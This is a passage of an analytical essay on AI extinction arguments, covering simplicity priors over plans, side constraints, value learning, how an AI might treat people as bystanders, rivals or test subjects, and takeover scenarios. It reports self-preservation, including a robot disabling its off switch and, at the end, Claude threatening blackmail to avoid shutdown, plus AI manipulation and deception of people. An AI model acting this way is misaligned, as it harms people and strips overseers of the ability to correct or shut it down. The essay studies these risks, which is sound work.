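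Turner accepts that the world limits what any planner can do. Someone in a corridor with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas, can't have both fruits in the next minute, whatever they want or however they think. The world also determines how much an AI reduces its chance of success by insisting on safety. If the best plan has a 90% chance of success and the best plan that harms nobody has an 80% chance, the AI gives up ten percentage points. Turner calls this loss the alignment tax. Whether an AI would accept it depends on the AI. The danger would come entirely from the task only if every way of succeeding did harm, as with the task of torturing everyone forever.

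Weighting plans by their length therefore assumes something about how AIs select them. An AI that is averse to lying will choose different plans from one that hates people, and a random draw weighted by length doesn't represent how either chooses. Turner does allow a weaker conjecture, that training an AI hard for success might by default lead it to choose dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

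One reader objected that counting the possible outcomes can be a good first explanation even when the selection process could in principle produce a rare one. Someone who closes a sliding door between two containers of gas will almost certainly not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door very fast could trap that many, but nobody explains an ordinary failure by the lack of such a device. The reader left open whether AI resembles this case. Turner replied that it would still be wrong to locate the problem in the set of programs rather than in how people generate programs.

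The comparison with gas shows when counting works. A person closing a door has no influence over individual particles, so counting predicts the result. Developers do influence which plans an AI prefers, though imperfectly. The less their training addresses a kind of harm, the more the AI's case resembles that of the gas.

Bensinger claims that current methods will produce AI systems whose plans are more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though neither is a good approximation. Bensinger adds that people trust plans mainly because they are used to plans that are weak or come from human brains.

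The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed this in a reply copied under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters in many small steps that reduce its errors, and Pope denied that this amounts to drawing at random from all the networks that make few errors. He added that humans also came from a search process, and their plans don't look random. Another commenter answered that training still draws at random, only with some networks more likely to be drawn than others. Pope replied that any training process can be described this way, so anyone who predicts disaster has to say what the probabilities are and how they differ from those in human learning.

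Pope is right that we can conclude very little from calling the process a random draw. Training may well favour simple networks, but that doesn't mean it favours short plans, because a simple network can produce long ones. For example, the 2,000-bit planner at the paperclip factory could produce a detailed scheme for winning over officials.

In language models, the starting weights come largely from human writing. Developers often fine-tune such a model by rewarding good answers while penalising it for drifting too far from the original model. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this is equivalent to treating the original model as a prior and the rewards as evidence. The ideal result of the training is

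new weight of an answer ∝ old weight × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is a million times likelier to propose a modest plan than a lethal one. If both plans earn the same reward, the modest one stays a million times likelier. The lethal plan overtakes it only if its reward is higher by about 14β. If β is small, a slight advantage is enough.

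The length of the plans affects this formula only through the original model. That model's weights reflect what people write, and people seldom write plans that kill everyone. Bensinger anticipates this reply and doubts that it would last. A system doesn't have to be human to model humans, just as it doesn't have to be a cloud to model clouds. Bensinger expects that a system able to both imitate people and invent brain emulation would be a rather alien process that happens to be good at imitation.

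The starting weights matter most clearly in the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. It responds to the worry that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer starts with some base distribution of actions, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. *When to use quantilization* explains that this can raise the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/q. If one base plan in a billion is lethal and q is one in a thousand, the chance of a lethal plan is at most one in a million. But if the base distribution were Bensinger's, with nearly all successful plans lethal, a quantilizer would offer almost no protection.

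### What a side constraint costs

The shortest successful plans might leave out the details. One commenter on Bensinger's essay expected them to look like "run this program on your computers, then do what it says", where the program is an extremely capable AI. The commenter thought the argument was close to circular, because the danger of the plans would come from the dangerous AI they contain. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation. In Bensinger's view, it matters little whether a plan kills people directly or by building an AI that does, and people who carry out an AI's plan by hand are in no less danger.

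The lengths of plans of this kind are easier to compare. One plan runs the general planner P with the goal of emulating a brain. Another runs P with the same goal and a side constraint, which limits how it may reach the goal, such as by forbidding it to kill people. The second plan is longer by the length of the constraint. If the constraint is c bits long and both plans succeed, the first plan is 2^c times as likely to be chosen in a draw weighted by length. That is about a thousand times as likely for 10 bits and about a billion times for 30.

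This is the best case for the view that harm is simpler. It still requires that killing people is the planner's best way to emulate a brain, because otherwise leaving out the constraint makes no difference. It also depends heavily on c, and the choice of language may account for nearly all of c. In "any extant formal language", to use Bensinger's phrase, c would be large, because a Python programmer, for example, would have to define a person, a death and what it means to cause one, but c could be tiny in a language that already has words for these things.

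### The complexity of human values

The case for a large c usually rests on the complexity of human values. Yudkowsky illustrates this complexity with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. The list includes life, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and few of these seem to reduce to the others. For instance, more freedom may make people somewhat happier, but an AI whose only goal was happiness could produce more of it by building brains that are always as happy as possible.

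Yudkowsky splits the idea into three claims: values contain many independent facts, no short rule generates those facts, and a description that leaves out a few of them may be worthless. He supports the second claim by pointing out that hardly any string of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990. That is true of random strings, but values aren't random, so the argument only shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes a short rule. For the third claim, he imagines an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed to describe a good life. If the missing 50 bytes contain the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy that life, the result might have no value.

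The discussion so far is about making the world as good as possible. An AI could spare people without knowing what makes a life worthwhile, by leaving them alone to work that out. A constraint against killing might therefore be much shorter than a full account of human values.

A very short constraint has gaps, however, and a capable planner may find them. "Do not kill people" permits an AI to sterilise people or keep them sedated. Extending the rule to forbid contributing to any death would rule out building a road. Closing the gaps takes more bits, and a rule against disempowerment has to define what counts as people being in control. Such a rule might still be far shorter than a complete theory of value, but it relies on several of the same concepts.

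### Learning values by watching people

An AI could also try to learn what people value from how they behave, and use simplicity to choose between explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails even if the AI can predict people's behaviour perfectly. They describe a person as a planner p and a reward function R, which measures how much the person values each outcome. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes, and p(R) is the resulting behaviour. The AI observes only this behaviour and has to infer both p and R from it.

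For any such pair, one can define an opposite planner that reverses whatever reward function it receives and then plans as before. If it receives −R, it behaves exactly as p does with R:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Someone who keeps eating chocolate may like it and be fairly good at getting it, or hate it and be very bad at avoiding it. The two explanations will always predict the same behaviour. They are also about equally long, because reversing both the person's values and how they act on them takes only a few bits, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

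Some absurd explanations of a person's behavior are probably even shorter than the right one. The person might value nothing and simply act this way. Or they might value doing exactly what they do at each moment, and so never make a mistake. The right explanation has to describe how people fall short of their aims, which the absurd ones leave out. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to cover how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

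Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but they may be quite simple. Even "people usually do better than chance at getting what they want" would count against the explanation that the person hates chocolate. So the result shows that some of the bits have to come from somewhere other than a preference for simple explanations, but not that c is large.

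### Short for a system that has the concepts

If an AI's world model already includes people and death, "do not kill people" might need little more than a pointer to those concepts. At 16 bits a word, the phrase is 64 bits long. Nobody has measured how many bits the rule would really need, but *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures something similar for ordinary tasks. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that performs the task to a given standard, and compares this with the length when the program can also use a trained language model.

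They tested three models trained only to predict text. Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Another of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure. Following instructions as well as possible took about 1.25 megabytes. These sizes are upper limits, since shorter programs might exist, and they exclude the standard Python software that the programs use.

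Further training can make the programs much shorter. One of the smaller models needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score in mathematics. After its developers trained it further, extending the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference to its score. That training included problems of the same kind, which may explain part of the improvement.

None of these tasks was about safety, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately say they "adapted" the models rather than aligned them. Still, although school mathematics is hard to define from scratch, a model that already has the relevant concepts needs only half a kilobyte to do it fairly well. It would be surprising if a rough version of "do not kill people" needed much more.

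Half a kilobyte is little for an engineer to write, but a simplicity prior penalizes it heavily. If c were 4,358 bits, a plan without the constraint would be 2^4,358 times as likely in Bensinger's draw as one with it. Even the 64-bit phrase, which a developer can type in two seconds, would put the odds against a safe plan at about 18 billion billion to one. The number of bits measures how much information somebody has to supply, and it gives the odds against a safe plan only if nobody supplies any. Developers supply a good deal through their instructions and their choice of training examples, so a low c means less work for them, even where a safe plan would be very unlikely in Bensinger's draw.

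### Understanding a constraint and being moved by it

The measurements concern what a model can do when a program directs it to a task. They don't show what an AI would care about when it pursues its own goals. In the paperclip factory example, a constraint against killing takes few bits to specify given the world model w, which already contains the concept of killing, but those bits still have to be put into the final goal g or the planner P that uses it.

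A commenter on Bensinger's essay argued that two copies of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, could have exactly the same world model but different rewards. They would understand death equally well but make different plans, and perhaps kill each other. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward function is an extreme case, since an AI that wanted the opposite of what people want would need to understand them in as much detail as one that wanted the same things they do.

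Ordinary training corrects misunderstanding more reliably than it corrects indifference. An AI that doesn't understand death will make wrong predictions about hospitals, wars and life insurance, and training on text will reduce those errors. An AI that understands death but doesn't mind causing it can predict all of these correctly. The same commenter was nonetheless fairly hopeful about language models, because they learn to reproduce human thought, which includes plans and value judgements as well as facts. If so, training on text also supplies some of the information needed to choose plans, although the text includes murderers' plans too.

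Right answers to moral questions are weak evidence that an AI has the constraint. Yudkowsky warned in 2016 that an AI whose moral answers seem to come from nowhere is more likely to have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it than to have found a simple core of morality. A language model's answers can come from the enormous amount of moral argument it was trained on. That explains how it can give right answers without trying to win trust, but it doesn't show that those answers would affect its plans.

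Developers can also train directly on behaviour. Bensinger argues that this is difficult because they can't let an AI kill people to penalise it, so they have to use imperfect substitutes, such as simulations. Suppose they penalise the factory AI whenever it causes a death in a simulated town. At least two rules would fit the results: "do not kill people" and "do not do anything the overseers would recognise as killing people". Both are short for an AI that has a good model of people and overseers, and the first is a little shorter. To tell the rules apart, the developers need cases where the AI expects a killing to go unnoticed but they know about it.

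## Sub-goals that depend on living people

An AI that never killed anyone could still imprison people, deceive them or experiment on them. Whether it had a reason to would depend on their role in its plan. They might be bystanders harmed by a side effect, obstacles in the AI's way, rivals who fight back, or means to something the AI wants. The AI would need to know far more about people in some of these roles than in others, and it would need them alive only if it were using them.

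### Bystanders, obstacles, rivals and means

In a World Economic Forum podcast, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of harm to bystanders. Suppose someone tells an AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it finds a chemical reaction that does this very efficiently but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Everyone would die over several hours. The AI could work out this plan from chemistry alone, without knowing that anything on Earth breathes.

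People are obstacles if the AI would do better with them out of the way. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell describes a robot that disables its off switch and tasers the other customers at Starbucks so that nothing stops it from fetching coffee. The robot has to know that the customers are slowing it down and that a taser will stop them, but it can ignore what they believe and want.

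Killing people who are in the way is often easier than imprisoning them, because prisoners need food and guards. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) says that an AI would prefer imprisonment only if its developers had some success in giving it human values. But an AI without those values might also take prisoners if it expected to need them later, or if killing them would turn everyone else against it.

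Rivals are harder to deal with because they respond to what the AI does. If an official suspects that the AI at the paperclip factory plans to take the town's electricity, they may disconnect the factory first. The AI therefore has to track what the official knows, what would look suspicious and how quickly the official could act. These details matter most when the two sides are evenly matched, and less when one is much stronger, as when a farmer sprays a field without having to predict what each locust will do.

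Using people as a means to a goal can take just as much knowledge. In a Carnegie Council (2020) interview, Russell said that today's chess programs are too stupid to think of bribing the referee or hypnotising the opponent, but that a smarter one might. *Extinction Risks from AI* describes a hypothetical robot that persuades someone to carry out its detailed instructions by promising to put that person in charge of the Earth once the robot rules the universe. A bribe works only on someone who wants it and expects to get it, so the AI has to understand that person's wishes and beliefs. Language models that tried blackmail and deception in experiments had to do the same. The AI also has to keep the person alive and able to work until the job is done.

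However, software can use people without knowing that they exist. Russell explains in the World Economic Forum podcast that the algorithm choosing what a social media user sees next represents the user only as a history of clicks. It learns which choices produce the most clicks in the long run. In his group's mathematical models, it gets those clicks partly by sending people a series of posts that gradually makes them more predictable. Russell admits that the evidence about real platforms is only suggestive, because the companies keep the data to themselves. If the models are right, an AI can manipulate people without any concept of a person, although it still needs a huge amount of information about what they do.

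| Role | Example | What the AI must know about people | Does it need them alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders | Everyone who breathes the oxygen | Nothing | No |
| Obstacles | Customers in the coffee queue | Where they are and what stops them | No |
| Rivals | Officials who could cut the power | What they know, want and are likely to do | No |
| Means | A referee who takes bribes | What they want, or how they have behaved so far | Yes, until the job is done |

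Bystanders can become the AI's rivals. If chemists noticed that oxygen levels were falling, they would try to stop the reaction. The AI could keep ignoring people only if it acted too quickly or secretly for them to respond, or if it was already too strong for them to stop. An AI can harm bystanders without knowing anything about people, but it may need to know a lot about them to keep them from stopping it.

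### Would an indifferent AI kill everyone?

Soares treats people mainly as bystanders and partly as rivals. He argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could use the biosphere's energy to think faster or launch its spacecraft sooner, even though the biosphere holds very little energy compared with the sun. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that launches sooner can reach more of them.

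People are potential rivals to an AI because they could build another superintelligence. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill them than to watch them so closely that no clever group could ever succeed. One commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to each person, and that this wouldn't take many resources even compared with feeding people. Policing eight billion people is far more complicated than killing them. But if the commenter is right, the extra resources would be negligible for a very powerful AI, so complexity alone gives it little reason to kill people instead.

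Christiano replies that even a slight preference for sparing people could save them. This argument depends on how little an AI would give up by sparing them. An AI that expects to expand for a billion years loses about one part in 12 billion of that time if it waits a month. Christiano compares this with human societies, which would spend much more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, or about $100 a year, on things they barely care about, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist.

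Soares thinks that giving an AI even this much concern for people would be almost as hard as aligning it fully with human values. An AI might care slightly about something similar to humans and replace them with a version it likes better. Soares compares this with people who decide to preserve nature but might redesign it to stop wild animals from suffering.

Christiano and Soares are partly arguing about different properties of a preference. Christiano's argument is about its strength, which can be extremely small, while Soares is more concerned with what it is for. A preference for living people in tolerable conditions would protect them, but an equally strong preference for something that merely resembles them might not. Christiano thinks preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI could, for many reasons, come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. That seems plausible,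 but it doesn't show that the AI would want people to be alive and in tolerable conditions.

Christiano also thinks rapid industrialisation is a more plausible danger than an AI that encloses the sun. If AIs built factories as fast as they could, the by-products might ruin the climate and kill a great many people. "Build factories quickly" is a simple sub-goal that doesn't refer to people, and the by-products of human industry already harm bystanders. The AI needs more knowledge to avoid this harm than to cause it. To keep the Earth habitable, it has to know what temperatures people can survive, what their crops need and how much pollution they can tolerate.

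Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover is a war between powerful AIs. Suppose two AIs start with the same number of factories and double them every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the Earth, the other will have twice as many. If they later divide everything in proportion to their strength, the AI that paused gets a third instead of a half, whereas a lone AI would lose almost nothing from the same delay.

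In a war between AIs, the complicated sub-goals could all be about the other AI, with people as bystanders. But a weaker AI that threatens a government needs complicated sub-goals about people, because the threat works only if the AI understands what the government fears and will believe. Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because one AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. The danger from conflict therefore depends largely on whether several AIs of similar strength would exist at once.

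The commenters in *But why would the AI kill us?* didn't settle on a probability of extinction. One first estimated a 50% chance that a hostile takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. The commenter thought that AIs might trade with others who want humans to survive, or might be slightly kind themselves. These are rough personal estimates, but they show that even people who expect a misaligned AI to take over disagree about whether it would kill nearly everyone.

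### Would an AI need people?

If AIs needed something that only living people could provide, they would have a reason to keep humanity alive even if they didn't care about it. The novelist Samuel Butler argued as early as 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. In 2012, LessWrong users tried to collect modern versions of the argument. One user recalled an interview in which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge suggested that humans could serve as a backup, because they would eventually rebuild the machines if all of them disappeared.

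Another participant argued that superintelligent machines would keep humans to study them. An AI that spreads through space might meet hostile aliens, and human history would offer clues about what other evolved species are like. Even an AI that cared only about gold atoms could have this reason to keep humans.

Even if people are useful to study, studying them has to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could do. The AI could instead learn about evolution from other species, raise a small number of humans, or simulate them. Other participants pointed out that the search for clues would bring diminishing returns, and that accurate reconstructions of history would include short lives and miserable conditions.

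The argument that AIs would need human workers is stronger, at least at first. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about ''formalizing instrumental goals*, objects that the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has no body and nothing it owns ever breaks. A real AI runs on chips that fail, and it depends on a power station, the people who work there, chip factories and those factories' suppliers. It may not know everything it depends on, so if it seizes resources carelessly, it could destroy something that keeps it running. Neyer concludes that an AI might be "extremely gentle" to avoid killing itself by accident.

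An AI would not necessarily protect itself by making copies, because two copies in different data centres could disagree and each might conclude that the other had broken down. Neyer thinks an AI would be safer if it supported the complex agents around it, including people. Neyer had worked on data centre reliability at Google and found that getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably was very hard. Humans can do that job and many others, use about 90 watts, repair themselves and produce new humans.

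Ngo replied that this is a good argument against suddenly killing everyone but not against gradually automating everything people do. People may be cheap workers now, but they won't always be the cheapest. An AI that disagreed with people would also have a reason to automate their jobs, because this would reduce their power over the future.

Donald Hobson, another commenter, went further, arguing that the robots could take ten times as long as people over each job, provided they were reliable and could build more robots. He estimated that photosynthesis is about a tenth as efficient as solar panels. If so, the land that feeds a 90-watt worker could supply about 900 watts of electricity continuously, enough to run a 2,700-watt robot for eight hours a day. This estimate leaves out the cost of building and repairing the robot, where Neyer's argument is strongest. But that cost would fall once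 robots could do most of the work of making robots.

Neyer accepted that the discussion could shift to what gradual replacement would look like, and suggested watching for a sealed data centre in which machines make all the repairs. Until one exists, AIs would depend on people. The Spectator observes that having to trick, bribe or frighten people would be a sign of a machine's weakness, since they could still switch it off. This dependence would protect people less as machines took over the maintenance.

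Trade may not give an AI a lasting reason to spare people. Economists have long pointed out that one country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But a trading partner also uses resources. Soares gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after the car was invented. Their numbers fell dramatically because their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. Soares thinks an AI would stop trading with humans once it could turn the matter in their bodies into a better trading partner.

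The argument that AIs would keep people alive because they need them is fairly convincing for as long as AIs lack other ways to get labour, repairs or information. An AI unsure whether its robots would work might wait longer before removing people, especially since removing them can close off options. None of these arguments shows that people would stay safe from an AI that can replace everything they do.

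### Useful but badly treated

Even an AI that needed people might treat them terribly. The essay *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* argues that an AI that wanted to learn and grow would recognise that it depended on humans and protect them from nuclear war and engineered viruses. It compares this with the way people feed and breed cows, pigs and chickens because they need them, instead of hunting them to extinction.

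One commenter replied that farming is a good reason to fear such an arrangement. Farmers starve battery hens near the end of their lives to increase egg production, kill male chicks because they won't lay eggs, and breed turkeys so heavy that they can't stand. An AI could similarly breed people who were clever enough to repair it but not to resist it. Ngo made a related point to Neyer, that many rulers who needed cheap labour got it by enslaving people, not by treating them well.

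In one of Russell's examples, an AI harms people because it needs them as living test subjects. According to The New World, he warned that a machine told to "cure cancer as quickly as possible" might give everyone tumours so that it could run trials in parallel. If each drug trial needed 1,000 patients and all eight billion people had suitable tumours, the AI could run eight million trials at once.

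The sub-goal can be as simple as "get more trial patients", which is a way of gathering resources. The rest of the plan is much more complicated, because the AI would have to cause the right tumours, give each person the right treatment, measure the results and stop people from escaping or fighting back. Its world model would already contain most of the necessary knowledge, because it has to know a lot about human biology to cure cancer.

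An AI would not necessarily choose this plan by default. GPT-4o rejected the same idea when Thorstad asked about it. An AI that wanted only the fastest cure might also find it quicker to test drugs on tissue or in simulations than to control eight billion unwilling patients. It would then have no use for the patients and no reason to give them cancer.

Because the AI needs patients, it would protect them, but only in ways that improve the trials. It would keep them alive long enough to produce results and perhaps treat other illnesses that might distort the data. It would relieve their pain only if that helped the trials. Similarly, an AI that used human workers would protect their health only as far as it affected their work.

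### Making people easier to predict

Living people complicate plans because they notice things, change their minds and react to one another. An AI could learn to predict them better, or change the situation so that it had less to predict. Kaj Sotala proposed in 2016, in *Simplifying the environment*, that the second approach might be a convergent sub-goal. The more parts of an environment affect one another, the more computation an agent needs to plan in it, so simplifying it would save computation whatever the agent's final goal.

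People do this all the time. They put their glasses back in the same cupboard so they don't have to search for them, and they live in buildings where the temperature hardly changes. Programmers hide the details of a program behind simpler layers. Sotala also suggested that AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go, gave up points to make its games easier to calculate, but later explained that the claim came from other people's comments rather than a citable source.

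Suppose the paperclip factory's electricity depends on ten officials, each of whom might respond to the AI's plan in four ways, giving about a million combinations. The AI could prepare for the most likely ones, or it could find a plan that works whatever the officials do. For example, it could sign a long-term contract with fixed terms, which would hurt no one, or it could lock the officials in a room. "Make sure their response doesn't matter" is a simple sub-goal that doesn't require detailed predictions, but pursuing it can be harmless or very harmful.

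A real planner has limited time and may need far less computation to find a reliable plan in which people can't interfere than one that depends on their cooperation. This is a better reason to expect simple harmful plans than description length, which doesn't measure the computation needed to find a plan.

Simplifying the world can be difficult, however. The AI has to get the officials into the locked room without anyone raising the alarm, so it may have to solve the complicated problem first. Sotala adds that destruction can make the world harder to understand. Human research describes the world as it is now, and much of it would be useless after a war. People usually simplify their surroundings by building things, such as houses and insurance schemes, instead of removing everything that might surprise them.

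An AI might also want to complicate the situation for its opponents. Go players who are losing sometimes do this, hoping the other side will make a mistake. Sotala suggests that defenders could similarly make the human response to a takeover very hard to model. If an AI had to remove such a defence before it could act, the attempt would warn people.

There are less violent ways to make people predictable. Russell's social media algorithms would be an example, if they change real users as they do in his models. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a similar problem for an AI that aims to satisfy people's preferences but has to find out what they are. Such an AI would need people as a source of information, and better robots wouldn't remove that need, because it comes from the AI's final goal. But the AI might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, for example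 by teaching people to want very little.

Nobody would have to die in that case, and people might even say they were content. The AI would have replaced the difficult problem of finding out what people want with the simpler one of making them want what it can easily provide. Russell compares this with the way culture and propaganda lead people to accept those who already hold power. Manipulating preferences is hard to rule out with a simple constraint, because education and travel also change people's preferences, and most people think those changes are good.

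### Suffering

An AI's plans could make people suffer as well as kill them. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, points out that an AI in control of the Earth might care nothing about preventing the suffering of less powerful creatures. An AI that treats people as bystanders or obstacles may kill them quickly, but one that uses them has a reason to keep them alive, possibly for a very long time.

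Comparing Russell's oxygen example with a programme of experiments on far fewer people shows how much this could matter. If eight billion people suffocated over six hours, their suffering would total about 5.5 million years. If an AI kept ten million people in painful experiments for a century, replacing those who died, the total would be a billion years, or about 180 times as much. This counts only time spent suffering. Extinction would also end everything good in people's lives and prevent all future lives, and many people would consider that a greater loss. But anyone who gives enough weight to extreme suffering could reasonably think the experiments were worse. The commenter who described the farm animals would rather not survive in a world where AIs treated people like that.

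Some uses of people would be less painful. An AI that needed careful, inventive workers might get better work from happy ones. It might also need people only briefly, or use simulations that couldn't suffer. The worst outcomes would require that people stay useful after losing the power to object, and that the AI gain nothing by treating them well. That combination may be much less likely than extinction. Tomasik leaves open whether a rogue AI would cause more suffering overall than the alternatives, which include futures in which humans stay in control and cause suffering themselves.

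## What goals and sub-goals trained AI systems have

An AI would harm people through simple sub-goals only if its final goal gave it no good reason to spare them. Many writers expect it to have no such reason because they expect its final goal to be simple. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand, calculates decimals of pi or makes paperclips than one with human-like values. If so, developers who learn to make AIs very capable before they learn to give them human values will probably build something like the paperclip maximizer.

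### Which final goals are easy to build

Bostrom's three examples differ in complexity. A few lines of code can define the decimals of pi, but not a paperclip. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) asks whether staples count, or C-clamps, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they snap at a touch, or clips in a computer simulation. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible needs answers to these questions, because it will make whichever kind is easiest to make. If a paperclip also has to be useful, the AI has to leave some paper in the world and some people to clip it, which makes it much less threatening.

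Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning on LessWrong, thought it pretty unlikely that developers would create a dangerous paperclip maximizer while aiming for something else. He argued that developers of a learning system have to instill goals indirectly, through training, and that a desire for paperclips is fairly complex to produce that way by accident, even if it looks easy to type in.

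Cannell still thought that extremely simple goals tended to be dangerous, and that they were more likely because they were easier to implement. The examples were curiosity and a desire to be in control, which researchers had some idea how to define mathematically. Either goal seems a more realistic threat than making paperclips. An AI that wanted control for its own sake wouldn't have to work out that power is useful, and it wouldn't lose interest if power stopped being useful for anything else.

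Petersen draws a more hopeful conclusion from the difficulty of specifying goals. If nobody can write a complex goal into an AI in advance, the AI has to learn it. Learning a sub-goal is fairly easy, because the AI can keep whatever helps with its final goal and drop the rest. Learning a final goal is harder to make sense of, because there seems to be no further goal to check it against. Petersen suggests that an AI could check it for coherence with everything else it believes and wants, much as people do when they try to figure out what they want from life.

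Petersen then argues that a coherent AI that plans ahead has to treat its future self's goals as continuous with its own. Software can copy and split itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on the same project. Petersen adds that the project extends back to the people who started it, so an AI that is unsure what "maximise paperclips" means should ask what its designers wanted paperclips for. Those designers share projects with other people, so the AI ends up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which is close to ethical reasoning.

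Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical in this way. The argument wouldn't apply if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and give an AI the goal of making as many as possible. Petersen accepts that in that case "we would still be in serious trouble".

The step back to the designers' intentions is the weakest. An AI could learn exactly why they wanted paperclips and treat this as just another fact about the world. Petersen mentions a philosopher's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible, and coherence alone wouldn't change his mind. Training can also fill in the details of a goal without any reasoning about what the designers meant. The designers of the key-collecting agent left open whether keys were worth collecting for their own sake, and the agent wrongly learned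 that they were.

So Bostrom's remark is plausible for goals that engineers write by hand, but it is a poor guide to what training will produce. A trained AI may well have a complex goal, but that wouldn't necessarily make it safe. As a participant in one online discussion pointed out, a lion's goals are complicated and vague, but sharing a cage with one would still be frightening.

### Goals with limits

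Limiting the scope of a goal may do more for safety than making the goal complex. A limit on quantity isn't enough. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips might recount them forever. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources first would delay the milk, but after delivering it the AI might still turn the Earth into computers to make sure that it had. A ten-minute deadline removes the incentive to keep checking, because nothing the AI does after the ten minutes can help it meet the goal.

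A repeating goal can have a similar effect. Suppose an AI has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. It could make a miscount slightly less likely by seizing the Earth and using it to check the total, but people might resist and ruin the next year's production. As long as resistance has any real chance of succeeding, the small gain in accuracy isn't worth the risk.

The AI at the paperclip factory has a deadline but no limit on quantity. It would have no reason to acquire electricity once the year ended, but until then it could make more paperclips by diverting the hospital's supply. Capping its output at a million paperclips would help only if it could easily make that many. If it expected in December to fall short, it would have as much reason to divert the power as an AI without a cap.

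### One goal or many

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected in 2026 to the idea that an AI has a single goal. He thinks pessimists treat a vague argument about incentives as proof. Their argument assumes that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow, coherent goal. According to Amodei, Anthropic's research on introspection and on the personas that models adopt shows that models are far more psychologically complex than that. He doesn't deny that AIs could become power-seeking, but thinks this is much harder to predict than the pessimists' argument suggests.

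AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) made a similar argument. It argued that language models have vaguely human-like goals because they learned mostly by imitating human text, and that they do not seem to maximise anything. It made these claims less confidently about reasoning models, which are trained further with rewards for correct answers to questions a computer can check. This training resembles the way AlphaZero learned board games and, the article warned, might pull models away from human-like goals.

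One critic of Amodei answered that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, not a theory about AI psychology. It helps to explain markets, biology and computer security, but the critic thought it explained little about current AIs because they aren't yet very powerful. The critic added that an AI with no tendency to seek power wouldn't be capable enough for the most ambitious tasks, and that even if somebody built one that was, somebody else could build a stronger one that did seek power.

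A defender of Amodei replied with the example of a programming agent. An agent that compares all possible actions by how likely they are to get the software written might notice that taking over the world would help. But training might instead shape an agent to do the sorts of things that produce good code. Such an agent could understand the argument for taking over the world without being moved to act on it, like most people who hear it. The defender pointed out that people think in both ways. They had to work backwards from the goal to reach the Moon, but experts in established fields often just recognise the right move.

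The critic's point about competition is serious, but it concerns which AIs people will eventually build, not whether a particular AI will seek power just because power is useful. Amodei's point is also limited, because an AI with many motives can still pursue one ruthlessly when the others don't apply. Experiments can show how much an AI's behaviour depends on what is useful for its task and how much on other things it has learned.

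### Where a sub-goal can come from

An AI may avoid being switched off because it has inferred that it can't otherwise finish its task, because training rewarded actions that kept it running, or because its training data included many stories about machines that resist being shut down. All three could produce the same behaviour in a single test, but only the first involves deriving a sub-goal from a final goal and a model of the world.

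Researchers can try to tell whether an AI avoids shutdown because of planning, habit or imitation by changing the situation. If the AI is planning, it should stop avoiding shutdown when staying on no longer helps. A habit or an imitation might persist. The instructions given in the test also matter. If researchers tell an AI to value its own survival above everything, its attempts to survive reveal little about what goals it would have without that instruction.

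### Blackmail

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. As Thorstad describes it, the researchers gave the company's model Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

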